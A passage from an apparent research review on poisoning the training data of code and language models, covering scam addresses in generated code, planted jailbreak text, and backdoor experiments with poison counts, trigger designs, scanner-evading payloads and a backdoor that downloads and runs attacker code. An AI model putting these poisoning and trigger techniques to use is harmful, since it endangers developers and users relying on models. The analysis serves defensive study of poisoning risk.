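One page is also about what the team's tests predicted. Its reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, or about one in 36. It kept 69.1% of the distinct pages from the blogger's trap. If FineWeb's makers applied the same filters to the early 2026 crawls, they would keep about 15 of the 495 Nepenthes documents and 38 of the blogger's 55.

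This shows that planted web text can get into a training corpus. The page was one of more than 443 million FineWeb documents the team searched, and nobody has shown that it changed a model.

### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a trading script the chatbot had written. The script sent the user's private key, which gives full control over the money in the wallet, to a scam website. The scammers had spread documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites, as Chen, Saba and colleagues explain in *Scam2Prompt* (2025). ChatGPT might have learned the address during training or found it through a web search, and the paper's account doesn't establish which.

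Chen and colleagues then tested how often other models produce such addresses without a search. They collected the 28,570 pages they could still read from two public lists of scam websites, and used language models to turn these pages into more than 265,000 programming requests. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) each wrote one program per request. Three security services checked the web addresses in the programs, and a program counted as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

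On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. Ordinary programmers would probably see a much lower rate, because every request in the audit was based on a scam page and the instructions called for keywords from that page.

The team also made a harder test from 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses. At least two of three reviewers had to agree that a developer might reasonably make each request. The team then gave the requests to seven models released in 2025.

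| Model | Requests refused | Requests that produced a malicious address |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1.3% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best partly because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% contained a malicious address. Chen and colleagues describe these figures as results of a stress test, not estimates of how often programmers would encounter the problem. All seven models now have successors, which may behave differently.

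### Training, retrieval or guesswork

Chen and colleagues excluded search tools from the main audit, so live search can't explain its results. In a separate test, they let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check its addresses for safety, which reduced its malicious rate from 50.0% to 29.4%.

The team concludes that the models learned the addresses from contaminated training data. This is plausible, but they didn't check any training data, and a model can also copy an address from the request or guess it. Of the 1,377 requests in the harder test, 342 contained a known scam address or domain. Others may have revealed the address because they included the service's name. In the example that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, the request included the name of a Bitcoin service, which was also its domain name. The models only had to add a common prefix or ending to produce an address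 that looked real. A comment in Grok's program described the address as assumed.

Chen and colleagues' strongest evidence for a shared source is that all four original models produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains, though only 1,119 of the same full addresses. The team argues that companies had collected the same scam pages from the public web. However, models that made up addresses from the same service name would also tend to produce the same domain with differences in the rest of the address. A made-up address is a less likely explanation for the 2024 theft, because the user asked for a legitimate trading platform and ChatGPT supplied the address of a different service.

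Researchers could settle the question by repeating the audit on a model with public training data and searching that data for the addresses. They could also remove service names from the requests and see how far the rate falls. Even if the addresses came from training data, the scammers may have written their pages to fool people rather than to influence a model.

The evidence that text planted on GitHub has resurfaced in a model is weaker still. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claim in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek R1 learned to ignore its safety rules from Pliny's GitHub repository, but they inferred this from the model's behaviour and didn't examine its training data. Pliny also claimed to have got past the safety rules of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max using text planted online months earlier. But The Stack, a technology news site unrelated to the dataset, quotes Pliny as saying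 that this attack used the model's search tool.

Timing can help distinguish training from search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and published it on a personal website. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the article's title, the ranking almost certainly reached them through search, since new training data usually takes months to reach a released model.

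### No confirmed backdoor

| Case | Highest level established | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Slopinator | The program is public | Evidence that anyone has uploaded its repositories |
| Poison Fountain | Stored | A released corpus that contains its output |
| The blogger's crawler trap | Stored | A released corpus that contains its pages |
| Nepenthes | Included | An effect on a model |
| Scam addresses | Published | Proof that models learned them in training |
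| Pliny's GitHub repository | Published | Proof that DeepSeek R1 trained on it |
| The hot dog ranking | Published | Any sign that training was involved |

None of these cases or studies shows a deliberate backdoor entering a deployed code model through scraped repositories. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such a backdoor would be hard to find. Even if someone used the trigger, the payload could look like the insecure suggestions that models make anyway. An outsider who suspected an attack usually couldn't search the model's training data, and the attacker's repository might be gone by then.

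The weight of this silence depends on how likely people would be to discover and report a real backdoor. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a deployed code model contains such a backdoor. Let *q* be the chance that someone would have found and reported it by now. If there are no false reports, then:

P(backdoor exists, given no report) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose *p* is 20%. If people would have reported 5% of such backdoors (*q* = 5%), the lack of a report lowers the probability only to 19.2%. If they would have reported 90%, it falls to 2.4%. Nobody has measured *q*, but it is probably low because such backdoors are hard to detect.

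There are other reasons to think *p* itself might be small. Groups like PolinRider can already steal passwords and cryptocurrency directly, without waiting months for a model that may never be trained on their files. A backdoor would appeal more to an attacker who wanted lasting, hidden influence over other people's software, and such an attacker would have good reason to keep it secret.

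## How many poisoned files change a code model in fine-tuning experiments

Nobody has confirmed a backdoor in a deployed code model, so researchers have had to poison models themselves to find out how many poisoned files a backdoor requires. Most of them fine-tuned an existing model on about 80,000 files, and 20 to 160 poisoned files were often enough to create a backdoor. But the researchers added every poisoned file to the dataset themselves, and a scraped corpus can be thousands of times larger.

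### Choosing an insecure setting

Schuster and colleagues attacked two systems that suggest how to finish a line of Python. One used GPT-2, a language model with more than 100 million parameters. The other was Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor. It is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads its input one item at a time. EleutherAI's later language models, also called Pythia, are unrelated.

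The team picked three settings that programmers often get wrong: the encryption mode, the version of the protocol that protects a web connection, and the number of rounds used to turn a password into an encryption key. For each setting, they inserted a line with an insecure choice into 800 ordinary files. They added these files to the code from 2,800 popular repositories and trained the models essentially from scratch. This experiment is therefore closer to pretraining than the later ones are, although training GPT-2 took only about 12 hours on one graphics card.

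The paper doesn't give the total number of files, so the poison rate has to be estimated. The team's test repositories with more than ten files averaged 94 files each. If the training repositories were similar in size, the corpus would have had about 263,000 files, and the 800 poisoned files would be about 0.3% of them.

After training, GPT-2 suggested the insecure encryption mode first 100% of the time, up from 0%. It suggested the old protocol version first 90.5% of the time, up from 2.2%, and the low number of rounds 77.4% of the time, up from 0.6%. A single model learned all three insecure suggestions. Pythia was harder to poison. It suggested the old protocol version first 39.5% of the time and never suggested the insecure encryption mode first.

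Overall accuracy barely changed. The poisoned GPT-2 models included the right answer in their top five suggestions 92.6–92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. However, they got worse at suggesting other items from the two software modules under attack.

These success rates are high partly because the task was easy. The completion system discarded suggestions that weren't valid in that position, so the model only had to rank a short list. Before the attack, GPT-2 ranked the insecure encryption mode among its top five suggestions in every test.

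Schuster and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 give insecure suggestions only in one chosen repository, which is closer to a true backdoor. Each attack used 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure files. The insecure option came first in 38–50% of tests on the chosen repositories, but also in 22–25% of tests on others. Limiting insecure suggestions to one repository was therefore harder than causing them everywhere, even with almost four times as many insecure files.

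### Writing the insecure code

By 2023, code models were writing whole functions, so Aghakhani and colleagues tested payloads several tokens long that the model had to write itself. They fine-tuned a pretrained 350-million-parameter model on the mix described earlier, with 160 poisoned files among 80,000. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of the model's suggestions was insecure.

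With ten suggestions per prompt, poisoned files containing ordinary insecure code succeeded on 41.9% of prompts, averaged over four vulnerabilities and several points in training. Putting the same code in comments worked about as well, at 41.3%. TrojanPuzzle, which leaves part of the payload out of the poisoned files, succeeded on 20.4%. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the success rates rose to 56.9%, 54.6% and 38.5%, respectively.

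Increasing the number of suggestions per prompt from ten to 50 raised the success rate only from 41.9% to 56.9%, which means that the model produced the payload readily for some prompts and almost never for others. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce the payload, the 41.9% rate would imply a chance of about 5% per suggestion, and the rate with 50 suggestions would have been about 93%. A programmer who sees only one suggestion would encounter the payload much less often than these rates imply.

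Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, used nearly the same set-up to test CodeBreaker, an attack that uses GPT-4 to disguise insecure code so that scanners miss it. They made one clean and seven poisoned copies of each of 20 files, so only 140 of the 160 files contained the payload. They tested each model on 40 prompts, with ten suggestions per prompt, and reported the best result from three sampling temperatures, which control how varied the suggestions are.

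In the main test, the payload was an unsafe way of building a web page and the trigger was a comment. After one epoch, or pass through the data, the three versions of CodeBreaker succeeded on 21 to 25 of the 40 prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the payload on only one prompt. The poison had no measurable effect on ordinary performance, either in perplexity on 10,000 Python files or in scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

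Some of the other attacks barely depended on the trigger. In one, the payload made a server accept connections from any network, and the trigger was an ordinary import statement. After one epoch, a CodeBreaker model produced the payload in 232 of 400 suggestions with the trigger and 203 without it. The poison had changed the model's output even on prompts without the trigger, so an attack success rate needs to be compared with the rate on those prompts.

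A poisoned suggestion also does harm only if a programmer keeps it. Yan and colleagues watched ten programmers use a poisoned model without telling them the study was about security. Nine accepted at least one of the model's two insecure payloads. This was a small laboratory study, and people may be more careful with code they plan to release.

### Competition from ordinary code

CodeBreaker worked poorly when many clean files contained the same trigger. In one test, the payload turned off the check of a website's security certificate, and the trigger was the import statement for a popular Python library. With the version designed to evade ordinary scanners, the payload appeared in only 22, 32 and 7 of 400 suggestions after the first, second and third epochs. For the web page payload, which also had a natural import statement as its trigger, the figures were 157, 139 and 113.

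Yan and colleagues suggest that ordinary code diluted the poison, and their file counts support this. About 0.95% of the files in their clean pool made the kind of web request that the certificate attack targeted. A random set of 80,000 files would contain about 760 of these, nearly five times the number of poisoned files. Only about 0.12%, or about 100 files in 80,000, used the function that the web page attack targeted, so the poisoned files outnumbered them.

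When the team used an artificial comment as the trigger for the certificate payload, the results rose to 178, 103 and 137 of 400. Ordinary files would rarely, if ever, contain that comment, so the model would have seen few or no examples of secure code following it.

The number of clean files that resemble the poison may therefore matter more than the size of the whole dataset. The evidence is limited, because the web page and certificate attacks also had different payloads. If the explanation is right, attackers face a trade-off, because programmers use common triggers more often, but those triggers also come with more clean examples that teach the model the secure answer.

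### Larger models, more clean files and more training

Yan and colleagues also tested a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and separately doubled the dataset to 160,000 files while keeping 160 poisoned ones. Averaging their results for the three versions of CodeBreaker gives the following shares of insecure suggestions for the web page payload:

| Model and dataset | Poison rate | After one epoch | After three epochs |
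|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 0.2% | 40% | 30% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 0.2% | 14% | 24% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 0.1% | 30% | 19% |

After three epochs, the three versions of the attack succeeded on 20, 23 and 16 of the 40 prompts with the larger model, and on 18, 19 and 18 with the smaller one, if success means at least one insecure suggestion in ten. By this measure, the team's description of the attack on the larger model as on par with the one on the smaller model, or slightly better, is correct. But the larger model produced fewer insecure suggestions overall, especially after one epoch, so it seems to have learned the backdoor more slowly in this experiment.

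With further training, the attack weakened in the smaller model and strengthened in the larger one, so the number of epochs can change which model appears easier to poison.

Doubling the clean data weakened the attack but did not halve its success. Over all three epochs, the share of insecure suggestions fell from 34% to 26%. It would have stayed at 34% if only the poison count mattered, and fallen to 17% if success were proportional to the poison rate. These figures combine payloads that responded differently. Two versions of CodeBreaker became weaker, while the third did slightly better.

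More poisoned files didn't necessarily help either. In another test, Yan and colleagues used all three versions of the payload at once, with 140 files for each. After two epochs, the model produced one of the payloads in at most 139 of 400 suggestions. Separate attacks with 140 poisoned files had produced 101 to 141. Tripling the number of insecure files had little effect on the total, possibly because they were variations on the same few originals. They didn't test whether the same number of files from more varied originals would work better.

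### When the attacker trains the model

Newer research has attacked much larger models, but it assumes the attacker controls training. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a helpful coding assistant. The trigger is the formatting style of the programmer's code, which many editors apply automatically. This is model poisoning, so the results don't show how many files an outsider would have to plant on GitHub.

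The attacker in this study also uses far more poisoned examples. The team first trained the model on more than 100,000 files from The Stack to recognise formatting styles. It then trained the model on 13,638 to 32,706 examples for each of five types of vulnerability. Half of these examples were poisoned, or roughly 6,800 to 16,400 per attack.

On test programs made in the same way as the poison, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote insecure code for 67–95% of prompts with the trigger and 3–25% of prompts without it, when it made one suggestion per prompt. The attacks also worked on models with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can choose its training data. The trigger raised the rate in these models by an average of about 62 and 60 percentage points, respectively.

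Ordinary performance fell more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of programming tasks, but the detailed results show drops of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.1 to 9.8 on MBPP. Some of this loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than the poison, because the paper measures the drops against the original model, not one fine-tuned on clean data.

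Tran and colleagues also report that the attack had almost no effect when they mixed the poisoned examples with the 100,000 style examples and trained a model on everything at once. About 8% to 12% of that mixture was poisoned, a much higher rate than CodeBreaker's 0.2%. They argue that the attack failed because the style examples outnumbered the poisoned ones.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the CodeBreaker results. A formatting style may be harder to learn as a trigger than a specific comment. But the mixture-trained model produced insecure code at nearly the same rates as the original model, both with and without the trigger, and the rates often matched to the first decimal place. Training on more than 100,000 examples would normally change a model's output at least a little, so something else may have gone wrong in this test. The test is therefore weak evidence that clean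 data protects a model.

### Comparing the experiments

The table gives rates by file or training example. For CodeBreaker, it covers the web page payload with a comment as the trigger.

| Experiment | Model | Training | Poison count and rate | Payload | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, GPT-2 | Over 100 million parameters | From scratch | 800 per payload; about 0.3% (estimate) | One insecure setting | 77–100%, top suggestion only | No overall loss |
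| Schuster and colleagues, Pythia | LSTM | From scratch | 800 per payload; about 0.3% (estimate) | One insecure setting | 0% and 39.5%, top suggestion only | No overall loss |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, ordinary insecure code | 350 million | Fine-tuning | 160 of 80,000; 0.2% | Several tokens of insecure code | 41.9% with 10 samples; 56.9% with 50 | – |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, TrojanPuzzle | 350 million | Fine-tuning | 160 of 80,000; 0.2% | The same, partly hidden | 20.4% with 10 samples; 38.5% with 50 | – |
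| Yan and colleagues | 350 million | Fine-tuning, three epochs | 160 of 80,000; 0.2% | Disguised insecure code | 45–48% with 10 samples | No measurable loss |
| Yan and colleagues, larger model | 2.7 billion | Fine-tuning, three epochs | 160 of 80,000; 0.2% | Disguised insecure code | 40–58% with 10 samples | – |
| Yan and colleagues, larger dataset | 350 million | Fine-tuning, three epochs | 160 of 160,000; 0.1% | Disguised insecure code | About 19% of all suggestions, 10 per prompt | – |
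| Tran and colleagues | 32 billion | Fine-tuning by the attacker | About 6,800–16,400; 50% of the final stage | An insecure function | 67–95% with 1 sample | Down 2.5–11.6 points |
| Tran and colleagues, single mixture | 7 billion | Fine-tuning by the attacker | About 9,000–16,000; 8–12% | An insecure function | No clear change, 1 sample | – |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because the experiments drew different numbers of samples and some payloads were much easier to produce than others.

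The lowest poisoning rate comes from an experiment designed to test a defence. Most of the attacks in Gao and colleagues' main CodeTracer tests, described earlier, used only 20 poisoned files, a rate of 0.025%. These attacks had success rates of at least 17%, but the number of samples per prompt is unknown. Among the experiments where that number is known, the lowest poisoning rate is CodeBreaker's 0.1%, with 160 files.

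Neither figure is a measured minimum. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could find the poisoned files, not how few would work. Yan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but never used fewer than 160 poisoned files. Schuster and colleagues likewise used at least 800 insecure files for each payload. An easy payload might need fewer than 20 files, and a difficult one many more.

### Why these counts don't apply directly to scraping

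The most obvious difference is that the researchers made sure the model trained on every poisoned file. Yan and colleagues started with about 1.08 million files from popular repositories, split them into groups, and drew their clean training files from one group. If an attacker had planted 160 files among the 1.08 million and the team had then chosen 80,000 at random, the training set would have included only about 12 of the planted files. An attacker would have needed to plant about 2,160 files to expect 160 in the training set, even before near-deduplication removed any copies.

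The datasets were also much smaller than a pretraining corpus. StarCoder2's main languages have 528.4 million files, about 6,600 times as many as the 80,000 in a typical fine-tuning experiment. At that scale, an attacker would need about 132,000 poisoned files to keep the poison rate at 0.025%, and more than a million to keep it at 0.2%. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned files rather than the rate, 20 or 160 might still be enough. CodeBreaker's results with twice as much clean data don't show which of the two matters in a dataset thousands of times larger.

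More ordinary code would also compete with the poisoned files. If the kind of web request that Yan and colleagues' certificate attack targeted were as common in StarCoder2's 56.2 million Python files as in their collection, about 536,000 files would contain one. The attack already worked poorly against about 760 such files. A trigger that appears in no ordinary code would avoid this problem, but programmers would be less likely to type it.

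The experiments also differ from an attack on pretraining data in the order of training. In most of them, the model had already learned to program, and the poison was in the last data it was trained on before testing. Poison in a pretraining corpus is spread among far more material, and developers usually train the model further before release.

Evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. Schuster and colleagues removed the least active 80% of units from GPT-2's final layer and then fine-tuned the model on clean code. The insecure encryption mode had always been the model's first suggestion and afterward never was, but accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on 8,000 secure programs without removing any units, and the attacks still succeeded on 60–98% of prompts. Their models had trained on thousands of poisoned examples,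 so the result may not apply to a backdoor learned from 20 or 160 files.

The test prompts also gave the attacks an advantage. Yan and colleagues took prompts and poisoned files from the same part of their collection, though they never used the same file for both, and added the exact trigger to each prompt. Tran and colleagues measured how much such similarity matters by testing their 32-billion-parameter model on three kinds of program:

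| Vulnerability | Programs like the poison | Real programs for related tasks | Random real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checking | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Unsafe file paths | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Unsafe system commands | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Unsafe web page content | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Unsafe database queries | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

Most of the attacks were much weaker on code that was less like the poisoned files. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a random program may never query a database and so has no natural place for an unsafe query. Success on carefully matched prompts therefore overstates how often a programmer would see the payload in everyday work.

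### Developers who fine-tune on public code

Some developers fine-tune models on public repositories, so the experiments describe a realistic attack even if they provide little evidence about pretraining. Aghakhani and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both assume this kind of developer. A company that downloads 80,000 Python files to adapt a small model would be in much the same position as the developers in these studies, and it would have less money than a large laboratory to spend on checking the data.

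The attacker would still have to get poisoned files into that smaller dataset, which may be harder than getting them into The Stack. Yan and colleagues took only the most popular repositories from each quarter, so a new repository with no stars would not have qualified. An outside attacker has no such opportunity when a company fine-tunes only on its own private code.

Fine-tuning therefore lowers the number of poisoned files an attacker needs, but it can also lower the chance that each file is included. Almost any repository can get into a large public pretraining corpus, but its files are then diluted among hundreds of millions of others.

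## Whether the number of poisoned files grows with model and corpus size

The fine-tuning experiments don't settle whether success depends on the poison rate or the poison count. If it depends on the rate, an attacker needs more files as the corpus grows; otherwise, the same number works in a corpus of any size.

One formula covers both hypotheses:

N = N₀ × (D / D₀)^α

Here N₀ is the number of poisoned documents needed in a corpus of D₀ tokens, and N is the number needed in a corpus of D tokens. The exponent α is 1 if the attack needs a fixed poisoning rate and 0 if it needs a fixed number of documents. If α is between 0 and 1, the number needed grows more slowly than the corpus.

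The two hypotheses soon diverge. Suppose 250 documents are enough in a corpus of 12 billion tokens:

| Corpus | Documents needed at a fixed count | Documents needed at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | 5,400 |
| 913 billion tokens (StarCoder2's largest training set) | 250 | 19,000 |
| 4.9 trillion tokens (The Stack v3's training subset) | 250 | 102,000 |

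If poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data, a larger corpus protects the model because the attacker has to plant more documents. But if the same 250 documents are enough at any corpus size, a larger corpus helps the attacker by offering more places to plant them.

### Early experiments at 0.1%

The first pretraining experiments measured the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The poisoned text included gibberish and answers to harmful requests.

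Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens takes 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that Yiming Zhang's team also trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether an attacker needs more documents when the corpus grows along with the model, as it usually does.

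### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, tested this directly. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, which extended the range down to 6 billion tokens.

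The team tested eight combinations of model and corpus. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus at random positions and ran each setup three times, which produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally without the trigger and produce gibberish after it. The team gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, which is much higher for random text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

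With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every combination. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual amount of training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, especially in the runs with 500 documents. By any given stage, the models had trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

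These results don't prove that the number is exactly constant, because the team tried only three counts. The minimum was between 100 and 250 in every combination, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the usual training data grew about 22-fold. That puts α at no more than about 0.3, which makes it hard to argue that this backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the training data. If the number kept growing at that rate up to the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3, about 600 documents would still be enough for this payload. This estimate assumes that a trend measured up to 260 billion tokens continues in a corpus 19 times larger.

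A more serious uncertainty is that model size and corpus size grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the effect of the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the usual 20 tokens per parameter separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. Developers often train code models on far more data for their size. StarCoder2's largest model trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, or about 270 per parameter.

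The payload was also much easier to produce than insecure code. A model produces gibberish if it just stops predicting sensible text, but to plant a vulnerability it has to write a program that does what the user wants and contains one particular flaw. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents.

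### How the poison is spread through training

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a second payload. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from EleutherAI's Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far. Switching to German is a more specific behavior than producing gibberish, but it still doesn't require the model to solve a task.

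How the poisoned samples were grouped into batches had a smaller effect. Models update their weights after each batch of training data. When poisoned samples made up a large part of a batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The team suggests that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate updates as well as a certain number of samples. A scraped corpus would rarely put many planted files in the same batch, so this probably wouldn't hinder an attacker.

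The team also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison after it has trained on more clean data. It took versions of the Pythia model from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned samples. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 samples, so the earlier clean training made little difference.

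### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse the others. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The team fitted this formula to the results:

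attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. The formula predicts that 80% success requires 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both figures are well below what the experiment required, perhaps because the published constants are rounded, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the number of poisoned examples needed.

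The learning rate, which controls how much a model's weights change with each update, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. When the team lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker can't choose the learning rate and usually wouldn't know it.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands.

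This later work, called post-training, had three stages. The models first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks correctly.

The team used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type during normal work.

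Most published attacks train the model on examples of the trigger followed by the payload. Hu and colleagues compared this with training on documents that state the connection as fact, in the style of a changelog or forum answer. The statements worked much better. With the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload for 92.7% of prompts after training on statements, compared with 3.2% after training on examples. The team suggests that clean post-training easily replaces a learned pattern of response but does little to correct a false claim the model has learned.

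At a poison rate of 0.1% by tokens, the statements gave these attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Path trigger, 32 samples per prompt | Path trigger, 1 sample | Rare string, 32 samples | Rare string, 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

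A user who asks once faces the lower risk shown in the one-sample columns, but that risk is still about 50% for the largest model with the path trigger.

The poisoned models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and models trained on clean data never produced it. The poison didn't noticeably reduce ordinary performance. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

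Larger models were clearly easier to poison on average, although identical runs with different random seeds varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Every model trained on the same corpus with the same poison, so these results show the effect of model size alone, not whether the number or the proportion of poisoned files matters as the corpus grows.

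A rate of 0.1% also meant a lot of documents. The team planned 10,000 topics in 50 styles each, which makes 500,000 documents. The lower-rate runs imply the same figure, since 0.01% of that corpus was 50,000 documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, so 500,000 is 2,000 times as many.

### What happened with fewer documents

Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison, but ran each case only once. They still trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, while they trained the smaller models on corpora closer to the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

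| Model and corpus | Trigger | Poison count | Poison rate, by tokens | Attack success rate, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion; 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion; 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion; 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion; 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
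| 0.6 billion; 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion; 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion; 40 billion tokens | Path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion; 15 billion tokens | Path | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0% |
| Five runs across the three sizes | Either | 250 | 0.00005–0.0003% | 0% |

The paper's abstract emphasises that the attack still worked at 0.0005%. At that level, the model produced the command for 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger (the 1.4% in the third row), or in about 22 of 32,000 individual answers. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, but it was very weak.

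The rows with 50,000 documents come closest to testing a fixed count for this payload. The success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.8%, then fell to 0.8%, as the model and corpus grew. This pattern fits neither hypothesis, nor does it fit a steady increase with model size. The 20.8% is more than twice the best result for the same model size in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. Differences between random seeds are probably large enough to hide any trend in single runs.

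Document length explains part of the apparent contradiction between Hu's results with 250 documents and those of Souly and colleagues. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly's about 1,680, so Hu's 250 documents contained only about an eighth as much text. The 2,500 documents that produced a faint effect in Hu's experiment contained slightly more text than Souly's 250. Nobody has tested whether the amount of poison needed to affect a model is better measured in documents or tokens.

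The team's strongest attack, the path trigger, failed in the 4-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents and succeeded on nearly every prompt with 500,000. The team tested nothing in between, so the most useful number, the minimum needed for the attack to work, is unknown. It could be a few thousand documents or a few hundred thousand.

### A planted preference

Graf and colleagues studied a payload that needs no trigger. They wrote short questions and answers favouring one company or product over a rival, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped.

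Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest had 20 times as much data as the smallest. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. At any given rate, the largest model therefore trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points before post-training, regardless of model size. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. If only the rate mattered, the shift should have stayed about the same across model sizes.

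The results also make it possible to compare models that trained on similar amounts of poison at different rates:

| Model size | Poison rate | Approximate poison tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
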